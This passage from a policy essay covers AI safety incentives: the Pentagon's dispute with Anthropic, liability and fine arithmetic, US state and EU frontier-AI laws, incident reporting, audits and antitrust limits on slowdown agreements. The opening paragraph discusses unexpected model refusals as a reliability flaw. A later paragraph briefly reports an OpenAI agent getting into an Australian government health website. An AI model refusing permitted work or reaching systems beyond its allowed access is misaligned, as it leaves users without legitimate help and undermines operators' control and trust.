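The Pentagon's complaint combines two different problems, unexpected refusals and a written ban on two uses. The refusals resemble a self-driving car's needless stops, since both make a system less dependable and more testing can reduce them. The ban is predictable, so a buyer can plan around it or choose another supplier. The refusals are a good reason to improve the model, but a weaker reason to demand that Anthropic drop the ban.

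Two courts ruled differently because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage government systems. Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government.

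On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not let the government blacklist a supplier for openly enforcing its own limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using its products.

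The contract was worth only about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could afford to lose it. The ban on contractors' use may cost it more, and a developer that depended on defence customers would have much more to lose. Because the court said motives did not matter, another developer that restricts military use for safety reasons could receive the same label. A rival that accepts every lawful use avoids that risk and can take the work.

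The dispute is good evidence that a government can penalize a supplier for restraint, but not that a race with foreign rivals was the reason. The Pentagon said it objected to depending on a supplier's restrictions, and an army with no foreign rival could object for the same reason.

International rules might relieve some of this pressure by setting the same limits for every army and supplier. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, but the governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

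The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline.

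## Laws, liability and agreements that change the incentive

No single remedy addresses every reason companies neglect safety. Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. Mandatory standards keep a careful company from being at a disadvantage against a careless one, and disclosure helps buyers and regulators tell the two apart. Some American states and the European Union now have safety laws for developers of frontier AI. But the state fines are tiny compared with the revenue at stake, and antitrust law may prevent developers from agreeing to slow down together.

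### Making a company pay for the harm it causes

Liability gives a company the right incentive when the damages it expects to pay equal the harm it expects to cause. If an accident does harm H and a court makes the company pay with probability p, the damages D should be:

D = H/p

Suppose a safety test costs $4 million and would prevent an accident that has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm. The test prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a company that was certain to pay full compensation would run it. If the victims had only a 30 percent chance of winning in court, the company would expect to pay $3 million without the test, which is less than the test costs. Courts would have to award about $333 million when victims won to restore the full incentive. This is one argument for punitive damages. By the same reasoning, an award like the Tesla verdict, almost six times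 the compensation, would be right if the company paid in about 18 percent of similar cases.

Larger awards do not help when a company cannot pay them. If the company has only $30 million, it expects to lose at most $3 million even if the victims are certain to win, so it skips the test again. A law could require the company to carry $100 million of insurance. The insurer would then charge at least $10 million if the company skipped the test and much less if the company ran it, provided the insurer could check.

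Askell and colleagues warn that harm from AI could exceed what any company or insurer can pay, and that developers may then give too little weight to the worst outcomes. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. The $132 billion that Anthropic held in September 2026 would cover just over 1 percent of that.

Small increases in liability may also have no effect in a close race. In the earlier variation on Armstrong's model where outsiders bore most of the harm, the leader stayed at its lowest safety level until it stood to lose more than 40 percent of its prize in a disaster. Raising that loss from 10 to 30 percent would therefore not change the leader's safety level.

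Courts are slow, and a settlement such as Uber's with Herzberg's family ends a case before a judge rules on the company's conduct. Victims benefit when the law states clearly who must pay. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could help outsiders such as Hugging Face.

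### Standards that bind every rival

A mandatory standard applies before an accident and to all competitors at once. In the earlier two-company example, each company earned 2 more by rushing, so both rushed. An expected fine of 3 for rushing would reverse that choice. Both companies would be careful and earn 6 instead of 3, and neither would pay the fine. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that it would not follow if its competitor did not. If the regulator caught only half of violations, the fine would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

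Drug companies also gain by being first, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures expensive in established industries.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended mandatory standards for road tests. Tesla and NHTSA had ignored some of its earlier recommendations, according to Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020). Two of the six Tempe recommendations asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from developers and to evaluate them. NHTSA proposed a programme called AV TEST, in which companies would choose what to share and how often. Its examples of useful information included photographs of the test cars. The NTSB classed NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable in *2020 Comments to NHTSA AV Test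 Initiative RFC*.

The NTSB's later status page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, gives no closing date for either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA has dealt with unsafe automated vehicles through investigations and recalls, and had completed only one rule on the technology by July 2025. A recall can correct a fault, but usually after the cars have reached the road.

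In two more recommendations, the NTSB asked Arizona to require a safety plan from developers and to have experts review it. In another, it asked the association of state motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same. Some states have set such requirements, but many have not, according to the NTSB.

In its sixth recommendation, the NTSB asked Uber to finish its safety management system. The board closed the recommendation in April 2024, more than three years after Uber had sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, so the closure does not show that Uber completed the work. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, had urged other developers to build such systems too. "You do not have to have the crash first," he said, according to Transport Topics.

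According to *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*, a safety management system includes safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The company decides who is responsible for safety, assesses each change before making it, checks afterwards that the safeguards work, and trains staff to report problems. US airlines have had to run such systems since 2018. Under one, Uber would have had to assess the risk of removing the second person from its cars, then check whether lone drivers watched the road. A regulator still has to inspect the system, because it depends on the company making honest assessments.

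### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53 lets each large frontier developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to publish and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies know the most about their technology and rigid rules could soon be out of date, so the law has companies disclose their methods and lets government check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed California's approach.

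| Law | Start | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
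| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate the riskiest models, try to provoke failures, secure them, report serious incidents |

The state laws make developers keep their promises but let them decide how much to promise. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break its framework secretly under pressure from rivals, but does little to stop it from weakening the framework openly.

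The American fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $1 million per violation in California. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much revenue in about eight minutes. If delaying a model cost the company 1 percent of a month's revenue, it would lose about $57 million, so a company that considered only money would pay the fine rather than delay.

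The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days of revenue, or $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Even a 5 percent chance of a $2 billion fine would outweigh the $57 million delay. However, the Commission uses the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company would pay less.

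The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The threat of restricted sales may deter companies more than the fine, since Cruise lost far more from the suspension of its permit than from its penalties.

Three bills in Congress would give the US government similar power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the resources that go into them. Of the three, it would address the race most directly, because it could slow all American developers at once. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress had passed none of the bills by early December 2026.

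### Letting outsiders see what a company does

Incident reports let regulators and other companies learn from a failure, but the company that reports one may lose customers or face a fine. Suppose an incident costs a company F when it becomes known, and concealment adds a penalty C. If outsiders would discover the incident with probability q, reporting is cheaper when:

q(F + C) > F

If a concealed incident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must be more than four times the incident's cost to deter concealment. For a $10 million incident, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, far more than the fines in the state laws.

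The other option is to lower F. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, Australia called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. In November 2026 it announced plans for mandatory incident reports and a regulator with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee then recommended that regulators should not use information from some compulsory reports to punish the company, though they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). This would reduce the harm a company suffers from reporting honestly but not remove it, because customers might still leave. Keeping the reports confidential would make that less likely, but buyers would then learn nothing from them.

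Whistleblower protection helps when managers know about a problem and do not act. Robbie Miller at Uber and the two OpenAI employees sent their warnings to executives responsible for the programmes. California now protects staff at frontier developers who report serious dangers to the authorities, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Protection does little if the authority receiving the warning lacks the staff to investigate or the power to stop a test.

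Outside evaluators can find problems that employees miss or keep quiet about. In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board review by 31 January, but they set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

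The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors have a reason to please their customers. New York's emissions-testing stations had the same incentive, and they passed more cars when they had competitors nearby. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and rechecking some of their work.

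Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for business, but they need money and skilled staff. People in the industry doubt that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, has enough of either, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### Agreements between rivals

Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation more likely:

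- Correct false beliefs, such as the belief that rivals do not care about safety.
- Work together on safety research.
- Open development to oversight, preferably in small steps that each side can match.
- Reward high standards, for example with early access to new computing hardware.

The employees' statement of July 2026 was an example of the first. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought its main value was showing that people at different companies shared the concern, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joint research can help even if companies still have little trust in each other, because a cheaper safety method reduces what each company loses by being careful, but neither step stops a company from releasing a model too early.

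A common standards body could go further. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, based on a US regulator of brokers and investment firms (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The body would turn the companies' public safety promises into practical tests and help developers test models before release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. They later planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, The Information).

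The planned AI body's lack of government backing is a serious weakness. Its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, can punish brokers, and the law requires most of them to join. Askell and colleagues note that experts generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's work and impose sanctions. Responsible Care had no such backing, and neither would the AI body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also rejected industry-wide coordination, so members might have to compete with a large company that followed none of their rules.

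An agreement to slow down would need stronger checks than an agreement on tests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes proposals to limit the computing power used for training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Evaluators could count chips and inspect records of what each one did. Limiting AI's role in research would be much harder, because the same model might write code both for a product and for its own successor.

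Another proposal would tie each step to a test result. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue. Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access could check any of these limits better than visitors could. Anthropic has compared this arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside large banks.

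### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its effects, but judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by rivals to slow development could look like a limit on output. Joint safety research is much less risky legally if each company still sets its own timetable.

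Safety is not a dependable defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Court held that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers defending an agreement to limit a race would have to make a similar argument.

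Companies also lack official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of making a pact to slow development, as Hetzscholdt (2026) describes in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*. The suit shows the legal risk of discussing such a pact, although public statements of support for a slowdown do not prove that the companies made one.

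Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill by Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

The experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a general antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Companies could, for instance, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Guidance seems enough for joint tests and research. For a slowdown, a law that set the limits would be safer, because each company would be obeying a regulator instead of making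 a deal with its rivals.

### Protecting a company from its shareholders

Anthropic has tried to reduce investors' power over its decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven founders control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Fortune described these terms in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

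Shareholders therefore cannot easily replace the board for delaying a model, but the structure does not stop them from selling their shares. AI stocks fell after the industry's calls for a slowdown in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Anthropic must also still pay for its computing contracts, and the structure does not prevent its customers from leaving.

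Founder control also protects safety only if the founders want it to. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta and has used the freedom this gives him to reject coordination. At Anthropic, the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend the trust's terms.

A nonprofit board's formal control of a company can fail when employees and investors oppose it, even if shareholders have no right to replace the board. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had not cited a safety failure as its reason for dismissing him. OpenAI had also capped its investors' profits, but Vipra and Korinek judged in 2023 that the cap, reportedly 100 times Microsoft's investment, was too high to remove the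 profit motive.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

A high-revenue company can pay for lawyers and auditors more easily than a small one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million but less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. When Anthropic called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. In Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting developers form a "safety cartel".

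Legislators can exempt small companies, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has asked them to reduce the burden on companies not at the frontier. New York's law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially by modifying an open-weight one. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that case, though the company would first have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

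Vipra and Korinek argue that a market with few developers may be safer because they are under less pressure to hurry, but that those developers also have more power to influence their regulators. They propose setting quality standards for the most capable models while stopping the leaders from shutting out new competitors. This fits the evidence better than exempting the leaders from antitrust law, since it does not require regulators to trust the companies' motives.

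### The cost of delay

Rules can also delay useful systems. Critics of the EU AI Act complain that it delays Europeans' access to the newest models. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting and how much risk the extra time removes. If a model would bring society $10 million of benefits a day, delaying its release by 30 days for testing costs $300 million. The delay is worthwhile if the testing lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident by more than 3 percentage points.

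Many of the new duties cause little or no delay. A developer can publish a framework, report an incident or protect a whistleblower without postponing a release. The objection about delay is stronger against compulsory approval, particularly if the agency has too few staff to decide quickly. A legislature could require approval only for the most capable models and set a deadline for each decision, but a short deadline would put the regulator under the same time pressure as the companies' own testers.
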